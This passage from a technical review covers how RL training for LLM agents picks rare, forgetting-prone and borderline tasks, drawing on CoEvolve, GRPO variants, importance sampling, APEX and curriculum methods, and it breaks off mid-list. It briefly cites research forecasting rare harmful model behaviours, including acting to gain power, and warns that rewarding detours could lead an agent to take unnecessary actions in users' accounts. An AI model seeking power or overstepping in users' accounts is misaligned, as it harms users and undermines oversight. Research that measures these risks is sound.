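CoEvolve extracts an action pattern from each rollout and keeps a running count of how often each pattern has occurred. Let c be the count for one pattern and N the total for all patterns. Once N has reached a set minimum, the program gives a rollout a rare-event signal if its pattern satisfies

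c / N < θ / 100 and c > 0

Yang and colleagues suggest θ = 5, which marks every pattern with a share below 5 percent. They do not define an action pattern or give the minimum for N. A pattern could be the full list of function calls with their inputs, the function names alone, or the set of apps the agent used, and the rule behaves very differently in each case.

At most 20 patterns can have a share of 5 percent or more. If 40 patterns are equally common, each has a share of 2.5 percent and the rule marks every rollout. The rule can also mark most rollouts when frequencies are uneven. Suppose there are 1,000 patterns, and the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The top three have shares of 13.4, 6.7 and 4.5 percent, so the rule marks all but the top two. The 998 marked patterns make up 80 percent of rollouts.

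The actual program probably marks less than that. On AppWorld, boundary signals made up 51.4 percent of all signals, followed by forgetting signals and rare-event signals. If Yang and colleagues list these in order of size, rare-event signals made up at most 24 percent, fewer than half as many as boundary signals. Boundary signals can at most mark every rollout, so rare-event signals would then have marked fewer than half of the rollouts. This suggests that the patterns are fairly coarse, which has the opposite weakness. If a pattern is only the set of apps, the rule cannot detect an unusual sequence of steps within a familiar app.

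Yang and colleagues also describe a rare pattern as one that recurs across several rollouts, to exclude chance events, but their formula accepts a single occurrence. Requiring two or three occurrences would not fully fix this, because the agent attempts each task eight times and may repeat the same oddity in several attempts. A better rule would require the pattern to appear in several tasks.

Because the counts cover all of training, they also respond slowly to change. A full run has 120 updates, each with 32 tasks and eight rollouts per task, for a total of 30,720 rollouts. Suppose a new pattern first appears halfway through, after about 15,000 rollouts, and occurs in a tenth of rollouts from then on. If each rollout adds one to N, the pattern's share of all rollouts so far will stay below 5 percent for another 15,000 rollouts, so it will count as rare under the rule until almost the end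 of training. A window of recent rollouts, like the one CoEvolve uses for forgetting, would avoid this.

A pattern that the agent has stopped using, or has never used, gets no signal, however low its share, because the program marks only rollouts that contain the pattern. Removing the signals lowered CoEvolve's average score by about two points, so they seem to select useful material, but they can only add practice around something the agent has already done.

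### When a rare pattern is a mistake

The rule does not depend on whether a rollout succeeded. An agent that calls a function that doesn't exist, or tries to like a song before logging in, may produce a very rare pattern. CoEvolve then instructs the explorer model to treat the pattern as a scenario that needs more exposure and to collect varied examples of it. The explorer also lists mistakes to avoid, and the system tests new tasks before adding them, which gives some protection against practising errors. Even so, the explorer may spend its limited attempts on variations of an error.

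The same problem arises with image classifiers. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, point out that common measures of difficulty, including Toneva and colleagues' count of forgetting events, give similar scores to images that are rare, mislabelled or complex. To tell these apart, they trained a network on half of a dataset until it classified every image correctly, then continued training on the other half and recorded when it began to misclassify each image from the first half. The network forgot mislabelled images quickly and rare ones slowly, and it continued to classify complex ones correctly.

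In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, 10 percent of the images were given wrong labels. In pairs of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled image, the forgetting time ranked the mislabelled image as more suspicious 94 percent of the time. Measures taken during the first half of training did so between 58 and 90 percent of the time.

An agent has a verifier, which gives more direct evidence of whether a rare pattern is a mistake. If the rollout succeeded, the pattern is probably not a serious mistake. A failed rollout is ambiguous, because the agent may have found the right function for a refund and then entered the wrong amount, in which case it needs to practise refunds. It would be sensible to check whether the explorer can complete any task using the pattern. If it repeatedly can't, the pattern is more likely to be an error.

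### Rewards for correct but unlikely solutions

Some researchers address rare successes by changing the reward or the advantage instead of writing new tasks, because ordinary GRPO tends to neglect these successes. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language with a checker that accepts only valid proofs. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. GRPO clearly improved pass@k for up to 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts the trained model proved fewer theorems than the original.

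To find out why, He and colleagues took the 32 attempts at each of 800 theorems and ranked them by how likely the original model was to write them. GRPO usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, and almost never raised that of the least likely ones. They corrected for this with an "unlikeliness reward". If G is the number of attempts and rank is 0 for the most likely attempt, a correct proof receives

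reward = 1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G

and an incorrect one still receives 0. The most likely attempt gets 0.75 if it is correct, and the least likely gets almost 1.

Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed: the three most likely and the least likely. Under ordinary GRPO, each success has an advantage of +1. With the new reward, the least likely success gets +1.33 and the most likely gets +0.80, while the failures stay at about −1. The method skips groups in which every rollout succeeds, so it doesn't create a gradient from differences in likelihood alone.

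In one pass through 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the original model proved 7,707, a model trained with ordinary GRPO proved 7,860, and one trained with the unlikeliness reward proved 8,023. The last model also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original. That penalty alone prevented the decline at high k but brought little further gain. Making two updates from each batch of proofs, with the same penalty but no unlikeliness reward, gave nearly the same result, 8,008. According to He and colleagues, the likely proofs reach the clipping limit during the first update, so the second works on the unlikely ones. The second update doubles the update time, so using the unlikeliness reward is faster.

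#### Why a group of eight can miss rare solutions

A correct solution cannot earn any reward unless the agent produces it during training. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often an update favours common solutions while missing a rare one. Let p be the agent's success rate on a task and q the probability that it produces a particular rare solution, which is included in p. The chance that n rollouts give mixed results but do not include the rare solution is

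(1 − q)ⁿ − (p − q)ⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that the rare solution does not appear. The other two remove the cases where every rollout is a common success or every rollout fails, since neither case produces a gradient. An update that misses the rare solution can make it rarer, because raising the probability of the common solutions leaves less for everything else.

The table gives the formula's results for a task with p = 0.5 and q = 0.01. It also lists the average scores on mathematics benchmarks that Plyusov and colleagues measured after training a Qwen model with different group sizes.

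| Rollouts per task | Chance of missing the rare solution in a mixed group | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 84% | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 92% | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 85% | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 72% | 39.2 | 70.1 |

In both the calculation and the experiment, groups of eight are worst for rare solutions. The close match is partly luck, because the worst size depends on p and q. A plausible explanation is that very small groups seldom give mixed results, so they change the model less, while large groups are more likely to include the rare solution. Groups of eight, as in CoEvolve, are common in practice.

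Plyusov and colleagues multiply every advantage in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of rollouts that succeeded and γ is usually 0.5. A group with seven successes out of eight keeps 35 percent of its effect, and a group with one success keeps 94 percent. With groups of eight, this raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 and pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6. The method only reduces training on tasks that the agent already solves often, and doesn't identify rare solutions.

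#### Rare strategies instead of rare wording

A solution can be unlikely only because of its wording. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a larger language model to sort the eight attempts at a problem by overall strategy. For a quadratic equation, factoring and the quadratic formula count as different strategies, but two ways of writing out the formula count as one. The method then divides each attempt's advantage by f^α, where f is the number of attempts that share its strategy and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of this scaling.

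The division also applies to failures, which may have the unwanted effect of penalising an agent more for failing with a new strategy than with a common one. With α = 1, if five failed attempts share a strategy, each receives a fifth of the usual penalty, while a failed attempt with a unique strategy receives the full penalty.

Hu and colleagues average pass@k over all values of k up to 256 to get a single score. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, a Qwen model scored 0.302 before training, 0.273 after ordinary GRPO and 0.335 with their method. On a set of medical cases, the three scores were almost the same (0.682, 0.686 and 0.690). On mathematics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, their method scored 0.291, the same as the untrained model.

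#### How much of the gain comes from rarity

Plyusov and colleagues' comparison of several methods, all with groups of eight, casts doubt on whether rewarding unlikely solutions has a special benefit. The unlikeliness reward from He et al. reached a pass@256 of 69.1, compared with 64.1 for ordinary GRPO. But ordinary GRPO with a lower learning rate reached 69.2. Differential smoothing did best, with 73.8, and the untrained model scored 70.5. Much of the benefit at high k may therefore come from changing the model less, which doesn't require identifying rare solutions.

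Plyusov and colleagues also trained a model on mazes in which only one route counted as correct. Their weighting improved pass@256 there too, so the loss of rare alternative solutions to the same problem can't be the only cause of the decline at high k.

None of these experiments trained an agent that uses tools over many steps, and the methods may work less well for such agents. An unusual proof is no less valid than a common one. An agent that marks the right songs as liked after a long, unusual detour has also succeeded, but rewarding the detour could make the agent slower or lead it to take unnecessary actions in the user's accounts.

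### How long it takes to meet a rare event

Rewards for unlikely solutions and CoEvolve's counts can only use what appears in a rollout. If an event occurs in one of every 1,000 episodes, and episodes are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n episodes is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That chance is 9.5 percent for 100 episodes and 63 percent for 1,000. A 95 percent chance of seeing the event at least once takes about 3,000 episodes, and the same chance of seeing it at least ten times takes about 15,700.

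CoEvolve's 30,720 rollouts are not independent samples of what can happen, because they repeat the same tasks. Whether a card has expired depends on the task and the user's data, so all eight rollouts of a task, and any later repetitions, involve the same card. The chance of meeting an expired card therefore depends on the number of different tasks, and CoEvolve starts with about 100. If one task in 1,000 involves an expired card, there is a 90.5 percent chance that none of the starting tasks does. The explorer may add such a task later, but no rare-event signal will direct it to do so.

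The same arithmetic limits what a developer can conclude from not seeing an event. After 3,000 independent episodes without the event, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about one in 1,000. An agent that handles a million requests could still meet the event hundreds of times.

### Sampling rare events on purpose

A developer who can control the conditions of an episode can make rare events happen more often. In a simulation, a program can make the card expire in 20 percent of episodes instead of 0.1 percent. A thousand episodes then contain about 200 expired cards instead of one, which is enough to measure how well the agent deals with them. But the results no longer represent real use, so any overall estimate must be corrected for the higher rate.

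The standard correction is importance sampling, which physicists developed around 1950 for problems such as estimating how many neutrons get through a thick shield. They simulated rare paths more often than they really occur and gave each one less weight. The weight of an episode is its real probability divided by its probability under the changed sampling. An expired card gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005, and any other episode gets 0.999 / 0.8, or about 1.25. The 200 expired cards in 1,000 episodes therefore count as 200 × 0.005 = 1, which matches the real frequency.

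Suppose the agent fails half of the tasks with an expired card and 10 percent of the others. In the modified simulation, it fails 18 percent of tasks. Applying the weights brings the estimate back to the true rate in real use, about 10.04 percent. Both averages obscure the 50 percent failure rate on expired cards, the weighted one almost completely, so a developer who cares about events with serious consequences should report that rate separately.

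Importance sampling requires knowing how much the new procedure changes each episode's probability. That is easy when a program sets the card's status at random, but much harder when a language model writes tasks after reading a marked rollout, as in CoEvolve, because nobody knows how likely the model was to write each task or how often users would ask for it. A developer could estimate the weights from logs of real requests, but events absent from the logs would still have no reliable weight.

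### Predicting failures before they happen

Making cards expire more often works because the developer already suspects that expired cards cause trouble. When the dangerous conditions are unknown, a model can learn to predict them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), with agents that drove a simulated car or controlled a simulated humanoid. The finished agents failed too seldom for a model to learn from their failures, but earlier versions saved during training failed much more often. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on those earlier failures and used it to choose starting conditions for testing the finished agent.

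Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 episodes, but all its failures come from 1 percent of starting conditions, in which it fails one time in ten. Random testing needs 1,000 episodes on average to find a failure. If a predictor identifies that 1 percent, testing only those conditions takes ten episodes on average. In their experiments, Uesato and colleagues found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than random testing, in minutes or hours instead of days.

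Importance weights keep the estimated failure rate unbiased even when the predictor is poor, as long as every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of selection. The estimate is most precise when the program samples each condition in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If two conditions are equally common but one is four times as likely to cause a failure, the program samples that one twice as often. Testing only the conditions with the highest predicted risk finds failures faster but gives no valid estimate of the overall rate.

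The approach assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in situations similar to those where the final version fails. This is plausible for an agent that improves steadily, but less so for failures that training introduces, such as the loss of a skill, because the early versions would not have had them. An LLM agent's early rollouts could be used to train a similar predictor, though a description of an app's contents and a user's request is harder to learn from than a car's starting position.

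#### Forecasting from many small probabilities

A developer may test a few thousand requests, see no harmful response, and then release a model that receives billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test request produces a harmful response, instead of recording only whether one occurred. This can reveal a risk that ordinary sampling would miss, because a request that produces a harmful response one time in a million will almost certainly look safe in a single test.

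They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows. By fitting the upper end of the distribution in a small test, they could forecast the highest probabilities in a set with up to 1,000 times as many requests. The behaviours included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and acting to gain power.

Such a forecast estimates how large a risk will become, but doesn't identify the requests that will cause it. It also relies on the test requests resembling those in real use. The riskiest test requests are probably more useful than the forecast for choosing what an agent should practise, because a developer can build tasks around them straight away.

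### Searching for what the agent has never tried

Failure prediction directs tests towards danger, but an agent that is still learning may also need to discover actions that work better than its usual ones. Count-based exploration, an old approach in reinforcement learning, adds a bonus to the reward when the agent reaches a state it has seldom visited. A typical bonus is β / √n, where n is the number of visits to the state and β sets the bonus's size, so the bonus on the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus on the first. Unlike CoEvolve's rule, which marks a rare pattern after it has happened, the bonus makes the agent more likely to seek out rare states.

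Counting is difficult here for the same reason as in CoEvolve. An app rarely returns exactly the same text twice, so an exact count would treat almost every state as new. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) gave similar states the same code and counted the codes, but the result depends on which differences the code ignores. A bonus can also reward useless novelty, such as a page that shows a different random number at every visit.

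#### APEX: a map of untried directions

*APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to record what an agent noticed but did not try. The agents' weights stay fixed, and they improve through notes carried over from one episode to the next. In a small test maze, an agent that wrote reflections on its past attempts settled on a route to a reward of 40 and never found the reward of 80 elsewhere. The same model without memory sometimes found the larger reward because it kept wandering.

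APEX keeps a map of milestones, such as "collect the brass lantern", with links that show which milestones must come first. Each milestone has a count of attempts, an average reward and a measure of how much the rewards vary. The system works as follows:

1. During an episode, it considers the milestones whose prerequisites the agent has met. It picks an untried one if there is one. Otherwise it draws a random value for each milestone, centred on the average reward and more spread out when the reward is uncertain, and picks the highest.
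2. After the episode, a language model summarises what the agent achieved and lists opportunities it saw but did not pursue.
3. Every five episodes, a language model corrects the map, updates the rewards and adds up to six new milestones from the untried opportunities. Li and colleagues call this last step Fork Discovery, and switch it off after episode 30 so that the agent can concentrate on what works.

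Unlike CoEvolve's rule, Fork Discovery can direct an agent to something with a count of zero. In the text adventure *Pentari*, the agent had found a chest but never deliberately tried to open it. After Fork Discovery added "Open Chest" to the map, the average score rose from 28 to 43.

#### What the APEX tests found

Li and colleagues compared APEX with an agent without memory and four agents that learn from notes or past episodes, using nine text adventures and 50 episodes per game. APEX had the highest average score over the last five episodes in every game. It led the next best method by a wide margin in *Pentari* (46 points to 19) and *Deephome* (103.4 to 56.8), but only narrowly in *Detective* (322 to 314).

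Two of the ablations bear directly on untried actions. The table gives average scores over the last five episodes.

| Version | *Zork1* | *Pentari* | *Ztuu* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full APEX | 73 | 46 | 29 |
| Without Fork Discovery | 65 | 24 | 5 |
| Usually picks the milestone with the highest average reward | 48 | 35 | 1 |

Recording untried directions helps in all three games, but much less in *Zork1*. The version in the last row also tries every new milestone before returning to old ones, but it did very badly in *Ztuu*. A first attempt can fail because the agent carries it out poorly, so the agent also needs to return to uncertain options instead of dropping them after one bad result.

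APEX also did best on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on realistic websites, with an average of 55.9 percent over the last three of five attempts. An agent that simply kept records of earlier episodes in its prompt scored 50.5. On tasks set on a copy of the discussion site Reddit, APEX led that agent by 14.4 points. When the agents had no earlier experience of the particular task, the lead shrank to 3.9 points, so most of the lead came from exploring the same task repeatedly. Repeated exploration suits a training environment, where an agent can start again, better than a user's real account.

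The size of these gains is uncertain. Li and colleagues do not say how many times they repeated each 50-episode run, and the variation they report appears to come from the final five episodes of one run. The default version scored 73.0 on *Zork1* in the main comparison and 70.2 in a test of how often to update the map. That 2.8-point difference is smaller than the 13-point lead over the next best method. But updating the map after every episode instead of every five cut the *Zork1* score to 34.6, which is lower than the score of the agent without memory.

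An explorer model could in principle use APEX's map to choose which actions to turn into training tasks, although Li and colleagues did not train a model's weights on what APEX found. The map would extend the search to actions the agent has not taken but has some evidence for. It still would not include a function that no screen or document has mentioned, or an expired card that no episode has contained.

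## Borderline tasks: practising where the agent sometimes succeeds

The boundary signal needs only the agent's current results on one task, whereas the forgetting and rare-event signals depend on records of earlier training. If the agent solves the task on some attempts and fails it on others with the same weights, the task is within reach but not yet mastered, and practice is likely to help.

### CoEvolve's boundary rule

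In CoEvolve, the agent produces K rollouts of a task, and each gets a result between 0 and 1. CoEvolve marks the task as borderline if at least one result is above 0.5 and at least one is below it. It then marks all K rollouts, including the successful ones. With K = 8, one borderline task adds eight marks, which may help explain why boundary signals are the most common kind on both AppWorld and BFCL. Yang and colleagues report that they make up 45.5 percent of the signals on BFCL.

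The rule misses a task only when the rollouts all agree, which K independent rollouts do with probability p^K + (1 − p)^K. It therefore marks a task with success rate p with probability

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

The table gives this probability for CoEvolve's groups of eight.

| Success rate p | Chance that the rule marks the task |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 94% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 83% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% |
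| 0.05 or 0.95 | 34% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% |

The rule also marks many tasks whose odds are far from even. If the success rates of all tasks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would mark 78 percent of them, and more than a quarter of the marked tasks would have a success rate below 0.2 or above 0.8. *DRIFT* (2026), which describes a training method for reasoning models, treats 0.2 to 0.8 as the range in which GRPO reliably gets a signal. The rule marks more tasks as K grows. With 64 rollouts, it would have a 96 percent chance of marking a task that the agent completes only 5 percent of the time.

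When rewards are either 0 or 1, GRPO's advantages are all zero only if every rollout gets the same reward, so the rule marks exactly the tasks whose rollouts produce a reward gradient. This would not hold with partial rewards. For example, rewards of 0.6 and 0.9 produce a gradient because they differ, but the rule would not mark the task because neither reward is below 0.5.

The boundary signal therefore marks tasks the agent is already learning from. Marking them doesn't add to that learning, so any benefit must come from the new tasks the explorer model creates from them. Those tasks produce a gradient only if the agent's results on them are also mixed. CoEvolve tests whether a new task can be completed but doesn't measure how often the agent in training completes it. Removing the boundary signal lowered CoEvolve's scores by about two points on average, which suggests that at least some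 of the new tasks are at a useful level of difficulty.

### Why intermediate difficulty helps

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the result of a single rollout has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and zero at p = 0 or 1. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a basic form of reinforcement learning, the expected squared size of an update is proportional to this variance, up to constant factors. The proof assumes that successful and failed rollouts would change the weights by roughly similar amounts before the rewards scale those changes.

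GRPO favours tasks with even odds of success less strongly than this suggests. Bay and Yearick showed that the update from one group scales with σ, the square root of μ(1 − μ), where μ is the share of successes. GRPO divides by σ when it computes the advantage, and without that division the update would scale with μ(1 − μ). When 10 percent of a group's rollouts succeed, the scaling factor is 60 percent of its maximum with the division and 36 percent without it, so fairly hard and fairly easy tasks keep much of their influence.

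Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, call p(1 − p) the learnability of a task and give a more intuitive reason for it. The agent needs a success to learn from. It gets one with probability p, and its success rate can rise by at most 1 − p, so the product is a rough measure of expected improvement. They also cite a proof that, in two simple settings, the task with the highest learnability is the best choice for the next training step.

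All of these arguments concern the next update. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, describes intermediate difficulty as a proxy for long-term improvement, on the intuition that short-term progress will add up. It may not add up, because an agent could succeed half the time on a hundred tasks about a function that no user needs, and learnability would rank all of them at the top.

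### From robot goals to difficulty filters

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to simulated robots, including a four-legged one that had to reach different positions in a maze. The robot got a reward only when it reached its goal, so at first it learned nothing from most goals. After each round of practice, the program computed how often the robot had reached each goal and labelled those with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9 as intermediate in difficulty. A generator network learned to propose more goals like these, and the robot practised on a mixture of new and old goals.

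Any lower limit below 0.25 and any upper limit above 0.75 gave essentially the same result. If each goal is attempted eight times, limits of 0.1 and 0.9 would accept those with one to seven successes, which is CoEvolve's rule.

Florensa and colleagues used coordinates as goals, and they assumed that a robot that can reach one point will sometimes reach the points next to it. An LLM agent can't assume the same about similar requests to an app. Changing "like every song in the queue" to "like every song in the queue from before 1990" adds only three words, but it may require a function that the agent has never used.

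Methods that generate levels for game-like environments aim to pick levels with high regret, meaning that the agent does much worse than the best possible agent would. Regret is usually impossible to compute, so these methods estimate it. Rutherford and colleagues found that the common estimates tracked the agent's success rate rather than regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

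Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability, doesn't need to estimate regret. With its default settings, the program generates 5,000 random levels, runs the agent on them and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). The agent trains for 50 updates on an even mixture of these levels and new random ones before the program searches again. Sampling For Learnability beat the regret-based methods in four environments, including robot navigation. Picking the levels with the lowest success rate would not work as well, because many of them have no solution.

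Researchers who train language models have mostly used intermediate difficulty to filter a fixed set of tasks. Qin and colleagues count three methods as examples of this approach. DAPO replaces unanimous groups with mixed ones, Bae and colleagues (2025) filter tasks by their current success rate during training, and VCRL (2025) prioritises tasks whose rewards vary most. In Qin and colleagues' comparison on image-and-text benchmarks, VCRL averaged 63.42, compared with 61.02 for DAPO and 60.25 for GRPO. Choosing among mixed groups, or returning to them, therefore seems to help more than just removing the unanimous ones, although these figures appear to come from single runs.

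Filtering takes a lot of compute when most tasks are hard. If every task had a success rate of 0.05, DAPO would sample about three groups, or 24 rollouts, for each group it kept.

### Writing tasks at a chosen difficulty

A system can instead train a model to write tasks at the right level. GenEnv does this with two copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. One is the agent. The other is called a simulator, although its job is to write tasks and the means of checking them. Each round works as follows:

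1. The simulator writes a batch of tasks, often variations on one starting task.
2. The agent attempts them, and the program computes the share it solves, p̂.
3. GRPO updates the agent.
4. The simulator gets a reward of exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²), which is highest when the agent solves half of the batch. The constant β sets how fast the reward falls away from that point.
5. The program drops batches in which p̂ is more than 0.1 away from 0.5 and trains the simulator to write tasks like the remaining ones, with more weight on those with a higher reward.

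GenEnv's agent solved 13.8 percent of the simulator's tasks at the start, and between about 40 and 60 percent for most of training. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 before training to 53.6. That gain includes the effect of ordinary training on the benchmarks' own data, so it doesn't show how much choosing the difficulty contributed. A better comparison is with a version whose simulator kept writing new tasks but never learned to adjust them. GenEnv beat that version by 12.3 percent on a validation test. It also scored 0.458 on this test, against 0.438 for an agent trained on a fixed set of tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. That set was 3.3 times the size of the original data.

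GenEnv's reward has a weakness, because p̂ describes a batch and not a single task. If the agent always solves half of the tasks in a batch and never solves the others, p̂ is 0.5 and the simulator gets the full reward, but no task produces a gradient. In general, if the tasks have success rates pᵢ with an average of p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

Only the first term on the right helps the agent learn. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof by considering tasks of similar difficulty, but their training procedure doesn't enforce this.

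*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures the success rate of each task separately. It starts with two copies of a small model, a generator and a solver. The generator writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct tool call, and the solver tries to produce that call. The generator is rewarded partly for valid, coherent tasks and partly for their difficulty, measured by how many of the solver's eight attempts succeed. The difficulty reward is 1 if the success rate is between 0.25 and 0.75 and falls off smoothly outside that band. The generator gets no reward for a task that the solver never gets right, because the task may well be unclear or impossible.

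Some rules are much stricter than others. The table applies each rule to eight attempts at one task, although GenEnv applies its rule to batches.

| Successes out of 8 | Marked by CoEvolve | Learnability | Tool-R0's difficulty reward | Kept by GenEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | yes | 0.11 | 0.58 | no |
| 2 | yes | 0.19 | 1 | no |
| 4 | yes | 0.25 | 1 | yes |
| 6 | yes | 0.19 | 1 | no |
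| 7 | yes | 0.11 | 0.58 | no |
| 8 | no | 0 | 0.11 | no |

Tool-R0 runs for three rounds. In each round, the generator trains first and then writes 10,000 tasks. The program removes duplicates and tasks on which the solver's answers don't consistently match the generator's, then selects a balanced mix of 2,000 easy, medium and hard tasks. The solver practises on these in order of difficulty. The agreement check removes many wrong answers, but it must also remove some correct tasks that the solver finds hard, which works against the difficulty reward.

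A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters raised its average score across five tool-calling benchmarks from 24.85 to 47.84. The same model scored at most 46.06 after training on existing, curated datasets. A version with 3 billion parameters gained much less, from 43.97 to 48.50. In longer runs, the smaller models stopped improving after about three rounds.

Without the difficulty reward, the 1.5-billion model reached 43.54, so most of the 23-point gain came from practising on valid tool-calling tasks of any difficulty. When the band had hard edges, so that the reward was 1 inside it and 0 outside, the model reached 44.10. Nearly all of the difficulty reward's benefit therefore depended on the smooth edges. Acikgoz and colleagues explain that a generator whose tasks fall just outside the band needs a signal for which way to adjust them. CoEvolve's yes-or-no rule doesn't have this problem,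 since no model trains on it, but it also doesn't show the explorer whether a task was nearly mastered or nearly impossible.

Both experiments differ from settings where agents act over many steps. Tool-R0's solver proposes tool calls without running them, and Guo and colleagues split the long household tasks in one benchmark into single steps. The results support the idea that difficulty matters when a model writes tasks, but they don't support any particular difficulty band for a task with thirty steps.

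### When luck decides the result

Mixed results don't always mean that the agent has something to learn. A tool may time out, a search may return different pages, or the verifier may make a mistake. If a verifier gives the wrong result in 10 percent of rollouts, a task that the agent always solves appears to have a success rate of 0.9, and CoEvolve's rule marks it 57 percent of the time. An impossible task appears to have a success rate of 0.1 and is marked just as often. GRPO then reinforces whatever happened to differ between the rollouts that passed and those that failed.

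A developer who controls the environment can give all rollouts of a task the same random events, which is impossible on a live website. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) sets up a test of this with customer-service tasks, such as refunds and cancelled orders, in which tools fail at random. In one design, all eight rollouts of a task follow the same schedule of faults, and in the other each rollout has its own. With a shared schedule, a fault that the agent can't avoid affects every rollout, so it can't make one look better than another. However, the agent meets fewer conditions each time it practises a task.

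Some tasks depend on luck however well the agent acts. If success depends on a coin toss, the success rate stays at 0.5 and the task keeps the maximum learnability. Florensa and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the robot can learn to reliably reach any goal it can reach at all. A system that can't assume this could also check whether practice has changed the success rate, as Matiisen and colleagues' teacher does. A coin-toss task would soon lose its priority because its learning curve is flat.

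The agent's own choices are random as well. Yang and colleagues sample rollouts at a temperature of 0.9, which makes the agent's choices vary, but test it at a temperature of 0, where it always picks the most likely next word. The agent may therefore always solve some of the borderline tasks in the test. Practising those tasks may not raise the benchmark score, but it is still useful if users will run the agent with some randomness.

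### What a success rate costs to measure

CoEvolve needs no extra rollouts to get its boundary signal, because GRPO already requires eight per task. Measuring the difficulty of tasks the agent is not yet training on does require extra rollouts. Rutherford and colleagues name this as a key limitation of their method, though their simulators run so fast that it adds little time. An LLM agent may need thirty calls to a model and an environment for every rollout. Screening 5,000 candidate tasks at eight rollouts each would take 40,000 rollouts, more than CoEvolve uses in its entire training run.

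Eight rollouts also give a rough estimate of a task's success rate, with a standard error of 0.18 if the true rate is 0.5. Suppose a system chooses between two tasks, with true success rates of 0.5 and 0.9, by picking the one whose estimate is closer to 0.5. With eight rollouts of each, it will fail to pick the first task about 10 percent of the time, counting ties as failures. That is accurate enough for choosing practice tasks, where an occasional poor choice does little harm.

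Another option is to divide the rollouts unevenly between questions. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of using 4 rollouts for an easier question and 12 for a harder one, instead of 8 for each. The gain can be small. If the success rates are 0.5 and 0.1, an equal split gives an average of 1.56 mixed groups, meaning groups with both successes and failures, and the uneven split gives 1.59. The four rollouts on the easier question are more likely to all succeed or all fail than eight would be, which offsets most of the gain on the harder question.

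### Tasks the agent never solves

The most serious objection to the boundary signal is that it ignores tasks on which every rollout fails. These may include the skills the agent most needs, and skipping them biases training towards what it can almost do already. More attempts help only up to a point. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that with a success rate of 0.1, all 16 attempts in a group still fail 18.5 percent of the time, and with a success rate of zero, more attempts never help. Keeping tasks in training when every rollout fails may also do harm, because according to *VeriGate* (2026), GRPO's penalty for drift can then make the model unlearn what it knew about hard problems.

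*When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists several families of remedies, such as extracting a signal from the failed attempts, correcting them with a known answer and giving the agent outside guidance. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026), a method called NAPO reached its first successes on hard mathematics problems earlier than the alternatives, without extra rollouts. Based on experiments with a single graph-search problem, Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding easier versions of the task to the training set. An explorer model could write these versions, but in CoEvolve the explorer receives a task with eight failures only if a forgetting or rare-event signal marks that task.

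#### Hints and partial solutions

If a task comes with a reference solution, the agent can start partway through it. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) applies this to hard reasoning problems. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 percent of them within 16 attempts. A controller gives the model the beginning of the solution and adjusts how much it gives until the success rate reaches a target. This made a substantial share of the unsolved problems learnable. The model doesn't train on the part it received, and it gets no help in tests. CoEvolve's tasks all have a proposed solution, so an agent could start the Spotify task already logged in, with both lists of songs fetched. The environment would have to run those first few steps before the agent takes over.

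*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives hints only after ordinary attempts have failed. Let p be the success rate without a hint, s the success rate of a retry with one, K the number of ordinary attempts and K_g the number of retries. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K (1 − s)^(K_g)

This is higher than the chance of at least one success in K + K_g ordinary attempts whenever s is greater than p. For example, if p is 0.02 and s is 0.3, twelve ordinary attempts produce at least one success 22 percent of the time, while eight ordinary attempts and four retries do so 80 percent of the time. The agent still has to learn to succeed without hints, so the method reduces them as the model improves.

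#### Changing the weights until a rollout succeeds

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Capability Boundary*, look for a first success by adjusting the agent's weights separately for each unsolved question. Their agents answer research questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. The method needs the correct answer to each question, but no example of how to find it:

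1. The program attaches a LoRA module, a small set of additional weights, to the model for one question.
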